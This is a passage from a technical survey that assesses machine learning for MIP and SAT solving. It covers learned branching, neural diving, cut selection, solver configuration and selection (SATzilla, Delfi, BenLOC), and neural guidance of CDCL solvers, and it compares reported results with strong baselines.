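On an ordinary processor, the graph network performs worse than SCIP's default rule in every row that includes it. The network's branching decisions are the same on either processor, so the trees are the same and only the time per call changes. In Gupta and colleagues' medium problems, the trees have about 1,000 nodes and the ordinary processor adds about 190 seconds, or roughly 0.19 seconds per node, which is *c* in the break-even formula.

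The hybrid model cut solving time by up to 26 percent compared with the next-best rule on an ordinary processor. On large auctions, though, SCIP's default rule was slightly faster, taking 211 seconds against the hybrid's 217. The default was also not always the fastest hand-engineered rule. On medium facility-location problems, plain pseudocost branching took 178 seconds, the default rule 214 and the hybrid 136. Switching to pseudocost branching, which SCIP already includes, would therefore have achieved almost half of the hybrid's gain over the default. Gupta and colleagues say that comparing a specialized model with a general-purpose rule is not completely fair.

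By 2021 it was unclear whether progress would come from better networks. *ML4CO* (2021) describes an entry in that year's contest of the same name, on machine learning for combinatorial optimization. The entry kept Gasse and colleagues' type of network and relied on careful tuning and suitable training data, which, according to the paper, are enough for state-of-the-art results. This claim concerns learned methods and doesn't establish an advantage over commercial solvers. Strang and colleagues likewise conclude that later, more elaborate networks brought only limited gains.

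Bayramoğlu and colleagues fitted a linear formula to about 100 features per variable, plus squares and products of these features, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. Between 297 and 2,043 coefficients remained on average, compared with 64,000 parameters in the graph network. The version in the table needed 5 to 47 solved instances for training, depending on family and size. It agreed with strong branching less often than the graph network did (57 percent against 62 on set covering) but was faster overall.

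This version beat SCIP's average time on all four problem families at all three sizes. On the large problems it cut the time by 6 percent for set covering, 11 percent for facility location and 25 percent for auctions. On large independent-set problems it took 500 seconds, compared with 1,173 for SCIP, although it solved 40 instances and SCIP solved 41. The comparison with the graph network is less controlled, because the simple models ran through SCIP's own programming interface and the network ran through separate software libraries.

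In the last row of the table, SCIP's default rule also beats the graph network running on a graphics processor, which it did not do in 2019 or 2020. By the time of that result, SCIP had moved from version 6 to version 8, but the machines and the software around the network had also changed, so the cause is uncertain.

All these experiments compare branching rules inside SCIP and allow cuts only at the first node. Gasse and colleagues and Bayramoğlu and colleagues also switched off restarts, in which the solver begins again with what it has learned about the problem. So "SCIP's default" here means the default branching rule in a restricted solver. None of the experiments includes a commercial solver, which can perform much better than SCIP. In *Supervised Large Neighbourhood Search for MIPs*, Robinson La Rocca, Cordeau and Frejinger (2025) ran Gurobi and SCIP for ten minutes on 791 instances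 of MIPLIB 2017. Gurobi brought the optimality gap below 0.1 percent on 442 of them, and SCIP on 273. A branching rule that makes SCIP 25 percent faster on auctions could still leave it well behind Gurobi.

### Branching by trial and error

A model that imitates strong branching also learns its weaknesses. Reinforcement learning avoids this by letting the model try out decisions and rewarding good results. Strang and colleagues' agent, PlanB&B, loses one point for every branching decision, so it scores highest when it produces the smallest search tree.

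A search can involve thousands of decisions, and it is hard to tell from the final size of the tree which of them were bad. Strang and colleagues therefore make the solver work depth-first, finishing the subtree below one node before moving to the next. Minimizing each subtree then minimizes the whole tree, so the model can learn from one subtree at a time.

Trying out a branching decision in the real solver is slow because it means solving two relaxed problems. PlanB&B instead trains a second network to predict a compressed numerical representation of the two new nodes and whether they will need further branching. During training, it searches ahead through these predicted nodes, much as the game-playing program MuZero does with positions, and shifts its branching choices towards those that did best in the search. In the main tests it doesn't search ahead, because that would count towards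 the solving time.

These are the average times in seconds on problems larger than those used for training. Multiple knapsack, the problem of packing items into several containers of limited capacity, replaces facility location:

| Family | SCIP's default rule | Imitation of strong branching | PlanB&B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 48.4 | 23.1 | 46.2 |
| Combinatorial auctions | 14.8 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
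| Maximum independent set | 90.0 | 38.6 | 41.1 |
| Multiple knapsack | 22.1 | 43.5 | 51.2 |

On problems larger than those used in training, PlanB&B clearly beats earlier reinforcement-learning agents. It also beats SCIP's default rule on aggregate, but takes more than twice as long as SCIP on multiple knapsack. Imitation learning is faster than PlanB&B overall on these larger problems. On problems of the training size, PlanB&B was about 14 percent faster than imitation learning, though the confidence intervals overlap.

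The times leave out presolve, which simplifies the problem before the search and is the same for every method. This omission matters most on small problems. On small set-covering problems, PlanB&B took 0.87 seconds and SCIP took 2.27, but presolve added 4.74 seconds to each. Including presolve reduces PlanB&B's time saving from 62 percent to about 20 percent.

Depth-first search explains part of the slow results on knapsack problems. On the larger problems, the solver found the optimum only at the end, so until then it had only weaker solutions to help it discard subproblems. The policy trained by imitation took 131 seconds on these problems with depth-first search and 43.5 seconds with SCIP's usual search order, which was still about twice SCIP's own time.

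Looking ahead during the solve can also help. On the larger independent-set problems, lookahead shrank the search trees by up to half, and PlanB&B matched imitation on solving time with nine simulations per decision. PlanB&B agreed with strong branching less often than the imitation model did, so the agent seems to have found useful choices of its own, which is the main argument for reinforcement learning here.

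### Branching on mixed collections

Learned branching has a weaker record in general-purpose solvers than on families of similar problems. A factory that solves a similar scheduling problem every day can train a model for those problems, but a general-purpose solver can't assume that the next problem will resemble the last.

In 2016 Khalil and colleagues introduced a method that trains a new model during every run. It uses strong branching for the first part of the search, trains a simple model to rank the candidates in the same way, and uses that model to choose among them for the rest of the search. Bayramoğlu and colleagues describe the method as competitive with a leading commercial solver on the varied problems of MIPLIB 2010. But Gasse and colleagues point out that the tests used a simplified solver, so the results don't show that the method could match a commercial solver at full strength.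 The trained models differed a lot from one instance to the next, which suggests that no simple formula suits every problem.

Zarpellon and colleagues later trained one model for many kinds of problems by giving it information about the state of the search tree, such as how the bounds had changed. The model performed better across different kinds of problems than Gasse and colleagues' network did, but SCIP's reliability rule still outperformed it.

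### Predicting values instead of branching variables

Neural diving uses a model to find good solutions early. *FMIP* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The network predicts a probability for each possible value of a variable.
2. It selects some of the variables and draws values for them from these probabilities. Repeating this gives several partial solutions.
3. For each partial solution, an ordinary solver fixes the selected variables and optimizes the rest. These smaller problems can run in parallel.
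4. The best complete solution is the result.

In the example from the start of this section, one partial solution might set *x* to 3 and another might set *y* to 4. The first leads to *y* = 2 and a value of 55, the second to *x* = 2 and a value of 58. Neural diving returns 58, which is the optimum, but it does not prove that no better solution exists. Running the smaller problems in parallel takes more processors, so a fair comparison gives the ordinary solver just as many.

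*Solving Mixed Integer Programs Using Neural Networks* (Nair, Bartunov and colleagues, 2020) introduced neural diving and compared it with a tuned version of SCIP, a stronger baseline than SCIP with default settings. On collections of similar problems, neural diving reached an average primal gap (the percentage by which a solution falls short of the best known one) of 1 percent 3 to 10 times faster than the tuned SCIP. On one collection, only neural diving reached that gap within the time limit.

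Nair and colleagues also trained a branching network to imitate a version of strong branching designed for large problems. With long time limits, its gap between the proved bound and the best known solution was 2 to 20 times smaller than that of SCIP's own branching rule on four datasets, and similar on the others. The two networks together clearly beat SCIP on four of the five datasets with the largest problems and matched it on the fifth. These comparisons don't show how the method would do against a commercial solver.

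Large neighbourhood search starts from a complete solution and improves it in rounds. In each round, most variables keep their current values and a solver optimizes the rest. A model can choose which variables to optimize. This has worked very well on single problem families. Robinson La Rocca and colleagues report that a method by Sonnerat and colleagues reached a final primal gap almost two orders of magnitude smaller than SCIP's on one family of packing problems, though training could take up to 48 hours. On large auction problems, a method by Huang and colleagues reached a gap of 0.09 percent after an hour, while the next-best method reached 1.61 percent.

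Robinson La Rocca and colleagues tested the idea on a mixed set. They selected 126 instances of MIPLIB 2017 on which both Gurobi and SCIP found a solution within two minutes but still had an optimality gap above 10 percent after ten. For each instance, they trained a model on the other 125, which took less than a minute, to predict the value of each yes-or-no variable in a good solution. The search then preferred to keep variables whose current values agreed with the prediction. These are the average primal gaps after ten minutes, as geometric means:

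| Method | With Gurobi | With SCIP |
|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 6.12% | 19.10% |
| Engineered choice (RINS) | 4.93% | 8.82% |
| Best learned choice | 4.47% | 7.36% |
| Random choice | 3.91% | 6.26% |

RINS is an established rule that fixes the variables that have the same value in the current and relaxed solutions. The learned choice beats this rule and both solvers, including Gurobi, which reached 5.14 percent with three threads and extra effort on finding solutions. But choosing variables at random works better still. Robinson La Rocca and colleagues therefore attribute the gain over the solvers to splitting the problem into smaller ones, not to choosing variables well. The selection of instances also favours this kind of search, since Gurobi had nearly finished most of the library after ten minutes.

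Better predictions would probably help. In a test on ten instances, Robinson La Rocca and colleagues replaced the model's predictions with the values of a known good solution and reached a gap of 1.07 percent. When they made 10 percent of these values wrong, the gap rose to 3.89 percent. The real models were much less accurate. One was right on 84 percent of the variables, but mostly because nearly all variables are 0 in a typical solution, and it missed 59 percent of those that should be 1. The best model for Gurobi was right only 36 percent of the time, because its training penalized missed 1s so heavily that it predicted far too many 1s.

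### Choosing cuts

A solver generates cuts with separators, routines that each look for one type of cut. In the example, two possible cuts are 2*x* + *y* ≤ 8 and *x* + *y* ≤ 6. Every whole-number solution satisfies both, but the relaxed optimum violates both, with left-hand sides of 8.75 and 6.25. Separators can produce many such candidates. Adding all of them would slow every later relaxed problem and could cause rounding errors, so the solver scores them first.

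| Candidate cut | Distance from the relaxed optimum | Alignment with the objective | Bound after adding only this cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*x* + *y* ≤ 8 | 0.34 | 0.996 | 58 |
| *x* + *y* ≤ 6 | 0.18 | 0.973 | 61.3 |

The first two measures take little computation. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the cut's coefficients and those of the objective, so it is 1 when the two point in the same direction. SCIP adds up four such measures with fixed weights, takes the cut with the highest total and drops any candidate too nearly parallel to a cut it has already chosen. Here the first cut scores better on both measures. It moves the relaxed optimum to *x* = 2, *y* = 4, a whole-number solution, so the problem is solved without branching or the second cut.

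The improvement in the bound from adding a cut is a more informative measure than scores computed without solving a relaxed problem, but it requires solving one for every candidate. Two early learning methods used this measure. In 2020 Tang, Agrawal and Faenza trained an agent by reinforcement learning to add one cut at a time, with the improvement in the bound as its reward. In 2022 Paulus and colleagues computed the improvement for every candidate during training and taught a network to imitate the best choice, much as branching networks imitate strong branching. Over a sequence of 30 cuts, their network closed the gap faster than both Tang and colleagues' agent and SCIP's default rule.

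Paulus and colleagues also reported promising solving times, but these excluded the time spent at the first node, where the solver adds the cuts. This omission matters because their method solves the relaxed problem again after every cut, while ordinary solvers add many cuts at once to avoid doing that. A better bound at the first node therefore doesn't show that the whole solve is faster.

Later methods are closer to what solvers do. Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to choose how many cuts to add and in which order, with results from the complete run, such as solving time, as the reward. This reward measures the right thing, but every training example requires solving a whole problem. Li and colleagues trained a model to make an earlier decision, which separators to run, and got promising results.

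Turner and colleagues kept SCIP's scoring formula and adjusted its four weights for each instance. A search over many possible weights showed that the right ones could improve results considerably, but the search is far too slow for normal use, so they trained a model to predict the weights. The predicted weights closed more of the gap at the first node than random weights did, but they did not consistently beat SCIP's default settings on total solving time.

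## Experiments with learned configuration and solver selection

SCIP has more than 1,600 parameters, including the four cut-scoring weights that Turner and colleagues adjusted. Algorithm configuration uses sample instances from one family to search for a setting (a value for every parameter) that makes the solver fast on the family as a whole. Algorithm selection chooses which of several solvers or settings, called a portfolio, to run on a single new instance. Both happen before the solver starts. An airline that schedules its crews every night needs configuration, while a contest entrant facing unknown formulas needs selection.

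### Searching for a good setting

SCIP has too many possible settings to test them all. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Nominate-then-Adjudicate*, chose 30 of its parameters and allowed two to eight values for each, which already gives about 7.9 × 10^18 settings. Testing them all at one per second would take 250 billion years.

ParamILS, an early configurator that can handle dozens of parameters, searches as follows:

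1. It runs the solver with the default setting and ten random ones, and starts from the best.
2. It changes one parameter at a time and keeps any change that helps, until no single change does.
3. It changes some parameters at random to get away from that setting, repeats step 2, and normally keeps the result only if it is better.
4. It repeats step 3 until the time runs out.

Running the solver takes up most of the time, so the version of ParamILS in most common use tests a new setting on one instance first and adds more only while the setting looks good. These are invented times for SCIP on three training instances:

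| Setting | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20 s | 50 s | 80 s | 150 s in total |
| One heuristic off | 25 s | – | – | Out after one run |
| More rounds of cuts | 12 s | 30 s | 45 s | New best, 87 s in total |
| More cuts, different branching rule | 10 s | Stopped at 77 s | – | Out, cannot beat 87 s |

*Sequential Model-Based Optimization for General Algorithm Configuration* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2010) describes SMAC, a configurator that, unlike ParamILS, uses a regression model to predict running time from the parameter values. SMAC tries settings whose predicted times are short or uncertain, then refits the model with the new times. Fitted to the four rows above, such a model would already predict shorter times for settings with more cuts.

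### Tuning CPLEX, Gurobi and lpsolve

In *Automated Configuration of Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2010), the same researchers applied ParamILS to 76 parameters of CPLEX, 25 of Gurobi and 47 of the open-source solver lpsolve. They tuned on half of each problem family and tested on the other half:

| Family | CPLEX, default | CPLEX, tuned | CPLEX speed-up | Gurobi speed-up | lpsolve speed-up |
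|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife corridors | 850.9 s | 16.3 s | 52.3 | 2.33 | 34.6 |
| Large auctions | 59.8 s | 11.6 s | 5.16 | 1.41 | 153 |
| Lot sizing | 47.7 s | 12.1 s | 3.94 | 1.25 | 27.4 |
| Knapsack | 4.87 s | 1.61 s | 3.03 | 1.20 | 1 |
| Shift scheduling | 524.9 s | 213.7 s | 2.46 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Small auctions | 0.74 s | 0.35 s | 2.13 | 1.71 | 5.56 |

Unlike the experiments with learned branching, these include commercial solvers at full strength. Gurobi gained least, either because its defaults suited these problems better or because it had fewer parameters to change. Lpsolve gained nothing on two families because none of the thousands of training runs finished within the 300-second limit, and ParamILS cannot distinguish good settings from bad ones without finished runs.

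CPLEX has its own tuning tool, which is a stronger baseline than its defaults. On seven families (the six above and a machine-scheduling family), the tool returned the default setting for three and a slightly worse one for another. On the other three, it improved on the default by at most a factor of 1.37. With the same total computing time, ParamILS beat the tool on six of the seven.

The exception was shift scheduling, where ParamILS had only 50 rather varied training instances. With more tuning time, it found settings that were faster on the training instances but slower on the test instances, which Hutter and colleagues call over-tuning. Even after the full two days of tuning per run, the tuned solver took 479 seconds, against 426 for the tool's setting. In the experiment in the table, the same budget had produced a setting that took 214 seconds, so chance also mattered a lot. Hutter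 and colleagues suggest that about 1,000 training instances are usually enough to avoid over-tuning.

Each tuned setting took up to 20 days of processor time to produce (ten parallel runs of two days each). Tuning saved 835 seconds per wildlife-corridor problem, so it recovers that time after about 2,100 problems. On the small auctions, it would take 4.4 million problems.

Changing a solver's parameters shouldn't affect whether its answers are correct, but some unusual combinations made Gurobi and lpsolve crash or return wrong results. So Hutter and colleagues checked answers against reference solutions when they had them, and counted a wrong answer as an infinite runtime.

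### Choosing a solver for one instance

A selector also needs training data, which consists of the running times of every solver in the portfolio on many instances. Given a new instance, it measures features that are quick to compute, such as the number of variables and clauses, uses them to predict each solver's running time, and runs the solver with the shortest predicted time.

Here is an invented example with three solvers and a limit of 5,000 seconds. Predictions are in brackets, and 10,000 marks an unsolved instance.

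| Instance | Solver A | Solver B | Solver C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 (150) | 900 (700) | 10,000 (4,000) | A |
| 2 | 2,000 (1,500) | 200 (300) | 1,000 (900) | B |
| 3 | 10,000 (6,000) | 3,000 (2,500) | 400 (800) | C |
| 4 | 300 (1,800) | 1,500 (1,200) | 2,600 (2,000) | B |
| PAR-2 | 3,100 | 1,400 | 3,500 | |

B is the best single solver, with a PAR-2 of 1,400, and the virtual best solver scores 250. The selector makes one mistake, on instance 4. If computing the features takes 10 seconds per instance, the selector scores 560, which closes 73 percent of the gap between B and the virtual best solver. If it had also chosen A on instance 3, it would still have been right on most instances, but its score would be 2,960, more than twice as bad as always running B.

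SATzilla brought this method to SAT contests. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) report in *SATzilla* that it won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition. Their later version predicts the performance score instead of the running time, so that the model is trained on what the contest measures. Nikolić (2011) writes in *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* that SATzilla regularly won in various categories, but finds it hard to understand and reimplement. Nikolić's own selector finds the training formulas most similar to the new one and runs the solver that did best on them. These selectors all leave the solving to existing solvers, so SATzilla's medals are evidence that learning can choose well among engineered systems, but not that it can replace them.

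Learning succeeded here more than a decade before Gasse and colleagues' branching network, and the break-even formula explains much of the difference. A branching network has to save enough time to make up for the computation it adds at every node, while a selector makes one decision per run. The chosen solver runs unchanged, so it keeps its proofs and guarantees. The training data are running times, which anyone can collect without access to the solver's code. When a better solver appears, the selector's developers can add it to the portfolio.

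### A neural network that chooses planners

*Delfi* (Katz, Sohrabi and colleagues, 2018) applied deep learning to the same problem and won the cost-optimal track of the 2018 International Planning Competition, in which planners must find a lowest-cost plan. It chooses from 17 engineered planners. Delfi converts the planning task into a graph and the graph into a greyscale image of 128 by 128 pixels, which it feeds to a small neural network. The network predicts how likely each planner is to solve the task within the limits, and Delfi runs the most promising one for all the remaining time.

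| | Training tasks solved | New contest tasks solved (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with the best training record | 1,956 | 93 |
| SymBA*, winner in 2014 | 1,867 | 121 |
| Equal time for all 17 planners | – | 113 |
| Delfi 1 | 2,282 | 126 |
| Delfi 2 | 2,236 | 105 |
| Perfect choice | 2,350 | 144 |

On the training tasks, Delfi 1 closed 83 percent of the gap between the best single planner and a perfect choice of planner for each task. On the new tasks, it closed only 22 percent, solving five more tasks than SymBA*, the best single planner there. This comparison is a little harsh, because nobody could be sure in advance that SymBA* would do best. Measured from the planner with the best training record, Delfi 1 closed 65 percent of the gap on the new tasks.

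Luck probably contributed to Delfi 1's win. Delfi 2 differs only in how it draws the image, yet it came seventh, and Katz and colleagues could not explain why. *Explainable Planner Selection for Classical Planning* (Ferber and Seipp, 2022) reports that when Delfi's developers retrained their model, the new versions did not match the winning one.

Ferber and Seipp also tested whether the neural network was necessary. They fitted a linear regression to simple properties of the task description, such as the number of actions and whether any action requires a fact to be false. Of the tasks from 2018 that at least one of the planners could solve, the regression solved 86.2 percent and Delfi 1 solved 86.9 percent, a difference of one task. The regression mostly learned to recognize the type of problem and assign one planner to each type. More complex models were not reliably better. A random forest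 solved 76.8 percent and a small neural network solved 70.8 percent. The evidence from planning supports learned selection but not deep learning in particular.

### BenLOC and the best single setting

A selector can look impressive next to a solver's defaults even when it has learned nothing about individual instances. If one setting is better on nearly the whole family, always choosing that setting is enough. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *BenLOC*, built a benchmark for MIP solvers around this problem. It sets four conditions:

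- The baseline is the best single setting for the dataset as well as the solver's default.
- The dataset must leave room for improvement, so the best setting for each instance has to be clearly faster than the best single setting.
- Reordered copies of a problem must not appear in both the training and test sets.
- The reported time must include any work that the solver has to repeat because the model made its choice late.

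Li and colleagues ran the commercial solver COPT on four families and on MIPLIB 2017. They tried 25 settings, and the models chose among at most four of them. These are the reductions in solving time with a random forest, one of the better models:

| Dataset | Against the default | Against the best single setting | Against the best single setting, early features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
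| Neural-network verification | 10.3% | 3.7% | −1.6% |
| Load balancing | 8.2% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Independent set | 3.2% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| MIPLIB 2017 | 2.5% | 2.5% | −0.2% |

The gain on set covering disappears because one setting is already nearly perfect for that family. On the other datasets, a gain of up to 3.7 percent remains, but most of it depends on features the solver produces while processing the first node. If the chosen setting affects that node, the solver has to process it again. With features available before the run, the random forest gains about 1 percent at best. Graph neural networks, which take the problem itself as input, did slightly better. The stronger of the two that Li and colleagues tested beat the best single setting by 1.9 percent on neural-network verification, 1.8 percent on load balancing and 0.7 percent on MIPLIB, but did 0.5 percent worse on set covering.

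Shuffling the rows and columns of a mixed-integer program leaves it mathematically the same but can change the solving time a lot, so researchers use shuffled copies as extra training data. Splitting copies of the same problem between the training and test sets can inflate the results. A nearest-neighbour model appeared to gain more than 9 percent on MIPLIB when copies were split this way, but gained 0.9 percent when they were kept together.

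One of BenLOC's authors works for the company that makes COPT, although the results are hardly favorable to learned tuning of COPT. The benchmark also lets the models choose from very few settings, which limits their possible gains.

### Why mixed instances are harder

Solver developers choose defaults that work well on varied collections, so a learned setting has less to improve on such collections. In BenLOC's MIPLIB results, the default and the best single setting have the same average time. To address this problem, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) combined configuration with selection in *Hydra-MIP*, tuning several settings of one solver and choosing among them for each instance.

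But the selector must then predict which setting suits a new instance. Zhao and colleagues give an example where their features made this impossible. They wrote two problems on the same network of 99 points. In one, the solver chooses points that are not linked to each other, and in the other, it chooses points that touch every link. The 20 features had the same values for both problems because none recorded whether the objective was maximized or minimized, or the direction of the constraints. Their running-time model therefore had to pick the same setting for both, and that setting was slower than SCIP's default on each. A language model given the formulations picked different settings for the two, and both were faster than the default.

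Across 16 families of synthetic instances, a running-time model shortlisted ten settings and a language model chose one. The language model's choices captured 27 percent of the possible gain over the shortlist's top-ranked setting. Total solving time was 50 percent below SCIP's default, but choosing at random from the shortlist already saved 41 percent. These figures exclude the language model's running time. SCIP's default solved these instances in 0.5 to 5 seconds, so one call to the language model could cancel the saving.

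Trying settings on the instance itself avoids having to predict which ones will work. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read COPT's log after each run, form a hypothesis about what was slow, and change a few parameters to test it. On the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set, the language model's settings were 1.58 times faster than the default, compared with 1.15 times for SMAC's, although SMAC searched only six parameters and the language model searched 42. *Log-Driven Semantic Tuning for Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on SCIP. On instances that the default settings could solve, ten proposals from the language model gave a larger improvement than 50 proposals from SMAC or either of two other conventional methods.

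These results suggest that good settings exist for many varied instances but are hard to predict. The factor of 1.58 is probably somewhat too high, because Luo and colleagues ran each setting once and picked the best without rerunning it, so lucky runs inflate the figure. It also leaves out tuning time, which could be up to ten times as long as solving the instance with the default. For an instance that takes 100 seconds, tuning could take up to 1,000 seconds and save about 37 seconds per run. At that upper limit, someone would have to solve the same or a very similar problem about 27 more times to make up for the tuning time.

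## Experiments with machine learning inside SAT solvers

Selectors such as SATzilla choose a SAT solver and run it unchanged. Researchers have also tried using machine learning in the solving itself. Some replaced the solver with a neural network, and others called a network once or a few times per run to guide a CDCL solver. A third group used no network and added rules that learn during the run with a few arithmetic operations.

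### A neural network in place of the solver

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, trained a network called NeuroSAT to predict whether a formula has a solution. It is a message-passing network, like Gasse and colleagues' branching network, but it works on clauses and literals. A literal is a variable or its negation, so the earlier formula, with five variables, has ten literals. In each round, the network updates each clause's numbers using those of its literals, and each literal's numbers using those of its clauses and its negation. The update for "not *c*", for example, uses the numbers of clauses 1 and 2 and of *c*. After 26 rounds, a small network converts each literal's numbers into a vote, and the average vote gives the prediction.

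NeuroSAT trained on millions of random formulas with 10 to 40 variables. The formulas came in pairs that differed in a single negation, with one satisfiable and the other not, so the network could not succeed by counting clauses or literals. On new formulas with 40 variables and almost 200 clauses, it was right about satisfiability 85 percent of the time. Selsam and colleagues could also read a correct solution out of the literals' final numbers for 70 percent of the satisfiable formulas, although the training data contained no solutions. With 200 variables and more rounds, that share fell to 25 percent.

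CDCL solvers are far ahead of NeuroSAT. MiniSat solves one of the 40-variable formulas with a little over a hundred propagations, in about a hundredth of a second at most, and modern solvers can handle practical formulas with millions of variables. On an unsatisfiable formula, NeuroSAT keeps searching and never produces a proof. Selsam and colleagues call it "vastly less reliable than the state-of-the-art" and say they see no obvious path to beating existing solvers. Their main aim was to find out whether a network can learn to search at all.

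### NeuroCore: new scores every 100 seconds

A year later, Selsam and Bjørner put a simplified version of the network inside CDCL solvers (*Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions*, 2019). One prediction on an industrial formula can take hundreds to thousands of milliseconds, so they call the network rarely and leave individual decisions to the solver's own rule.

VSIDS, a branching rule introduced in the solver Chaff, gives each variable a score that rises by 1 whenever the variable is involved in a conflict. All scores shrink by a fixed percentage after every conflict (5 percent in MiniSat). The solver branches on the unassigned variable with the highest score.

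The network, NeuroCore, predicts which variables belong to an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the clauses that is contradictory on its own. Selsam and Bjørner trained it on 150,000 unsatisfiable formulas, mostly derived from earlier competition problems. In MiniSat it runs once every 100 seconds, and its predictions replace all the VSIDS scores. The new scores average 10,000, but they decay by 5 percent per conflict, so an average score falls below 1 after 180 conflicts, or about 0.02 seconds. NeuroCore thus moves the search to a different part of the formula, and VSIDS guides the search again almost immediately.

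These figures are the number of problems solved. The competition set has 400 problems and a time limit of 5,000 seconds, and the scheduling set has 303 problems and a time limit of one hour.

| Test set and solver | Original | NeuroCore scores | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 competition, MiniSat | 187 | 205 | – |
| 2018 competition, Glucose | 186 | 206 | 206 |
| 2018 competition, Z3 | 161 | 170 | – |
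| Scheduling, Glucose | baseline | 20% more | 2.5% fewer |

The solving times include the network's computing time on graphics processors, but not the time for sending data to them.

As the last column shows, Glucose solved just as many competition problems when Selsam and Bjørner replaced the network's scores with random numbers, so most or all of the gain came from disturbing the scores occasionally. A programming error in an earlier version of their work had randomized the scores at every decision, which led them to report that random scores badly hurt the solver's performance. The network's predictions did contain useful information on the scheduling problems, but those problems suited it because its training data included easier subproblems of them.

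The baselines were also weak. Cherif, Habet and Terrioux later ran Kissat, which uses no network, on the same 400 competition problems with the same time limit, and it solved 271 (*Combining VSIDS and CHB Using Restarts in SAT*, 2021). Kissat solved 65 more problems than the guided Glucose, a lead more than three times as large as the gain from the guidance, though Kissat was newer and the machines were different.

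### NeuroBack: one prediction before the search

*NeuroBack* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) runs its network only once, before the search begins, and can do so on an ordinary processor. The network predicts phases, the values that the solver should try first for each variable. For example, the formula with four clauses has eight solutions, of which seven have *b* true, six have *c* false and six have *d* false. A solver that tries these values first finds a solution without a conflict, whereas the run described earlier set *a*, *b* and *c* to true and ran into a conflict.

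Wang and colleagues trained the network on backbone variables, which have the same value in every solution, using about 120,000 formulas. They then used it to predict phases for all variables. On held-out competition formulas, it predicted 89 percent of the backbone phases correctly. An earlier model by Wu predicted 78 percent of backbone phases correctly but did not make MiniSat faster.

A later version of the work tests NeuroBack in Kissat on the 400 formulas of the 2022 competition, with a limit of 5,000 seconds. The network could process only 308 of them within its 10 gigabytes of memory. Kissat solved 193 of these on its own and 203 with NeuroBack. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether the limit includes the network's running time, but that averaged 1.8 seconds and never exceeded 16, so it could hardly affect the totals.

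Ten more formulas is a respectable gain. Audemard and Simon, two leading developers quoted by Cherif and colleagues, wrote that solving at least ten more instances of a competition set generally indicates a critical new feature. Kissat-MAB, a much simpler method, gained about as much, solving eight more formulas from the same competition than plain Kissat in Biere and colleagues' comparison. Given the NeuroCore result, testing NeuroBack with random initial phases would help show how much of its gain comes from its predictions.

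### Networks rewarded for a shorter search

NeuroCore and NeuroBack learn to predict properties that are only indirectly related to solving time. These properties can also be useless as training targets. In graph colouring, for example, swapping two colours turns one solution into another, so the backbone (the set of variables that have the same value in every solution) is empty.

*Learning from Algorithm Feedback* (Tönshoff and Grohe, 2025) instead rewards a network for reducing the number of decisions the solver makes. The network runs once and gives each variable a weight and a first value to try. The solver multiplies its own score for each variable by the weight, so a variable with a score of 6 and a weight of 2 comes before one with a score of 10 and a weight of 1. During training, the network generates 40 sets of weights and values for each of 100 formulas, and the solver runs with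 each set. The network is then adjusted to favour the sets that needed fewer decisions than the average for the same formula. Repeating this 2,000 times takes eight million solver runs, which is practical only because the training formulas take a fraction of a second each.

Tönshoff and Grohe trained a separate network for each solver and type of problem, and tested it on larger or harder formulas of the same type. These are some of the average times in seconds, including the network's running time of about 0.1 seconds:

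| Test formulas | Glucose | Glucose with network | March | March with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 400 variables, satisfiable | 598 | 187 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Random, 400 variables, unsatisfiable | 1,896 | 1,113 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Colouring of 600 points, unsatisfiable | 194 | 155 | 314 | 197 |
| Breaking a cipher, hardest set | 162 | 65 | 467 | 169 |

The network makes Glucose 2.5 times faster on the cipher problems, and no other combination in the table comes close. On random formulas, the choice of solver matters far more than the network. March, an engineered solver known for its strength on such formulas, refutes the unsatisfiable ones 40 times faster without the network than Glucose does with it.

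These results concern narrow families of formulas, and the main experiments don't include Kissat. Tönshoff and Grohe describe their system as a small-scale prototype and expect large industrial formulas to strain memory and computing power. Work on neural guidance continued in 2026. *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers* also uses a network before the search, to predict the order in which the solver should first branch, and its experiments include industrial formulas. *Unsat Core Prediction through Polarity-Aware Representation Learning over Clause-Literal Hypergraphs* has the same prediction target as NeuroCore, and *SAT-ACT* trains a branching rule on preferences between decisions. There is still little evidence of an advantage over current Kissat. The ten extra formulas NeuroBack solved were a gain over the 2022 version of Kissat, and only among formulas small enough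 for the network.

### Learning-rate branching

A solver can also learn from the formula it is working on. *Learning Rate Based Branching Heuristic for SAT Solvers* (Liang, Ganesh and colleagues, 2016) replaced VSIDS with a rule that estimates how much each variable contributes to new learned clauses. The rule needs no neural network or training data and starts afresh on every formula.

Whenever a variable loses its value through backtracking or a restart, the solver computes a reward *r*, the share of the clauses learned in the meantime that the variable helped to produce. It then updates the variable's score *Q*:

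*Q* ← (1 − *α*)*Q* + *αr*

Suppose a variable has a score of 0.30 and receives a value after the solver has learned 100 clauses. It helps produce clauses 101 and 104, and loses its value after clause 105. It took part in two of five clauses, so its reward *r* is 0.4. With *α* = 0.4, its new score is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.34. The solver always branches on the unassigned variable with the highest score. Over the first 340,000 conflicts, *α* falls from 0.4 to 0.06, so later rewards change the scores less.

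Liang and colleagues added two refinements. One credits variables that nearly took part in a learned clause. The other lowers the score of every unassigned variable by 5 percent after each conflict, which keeps the search in the same region of the formula.

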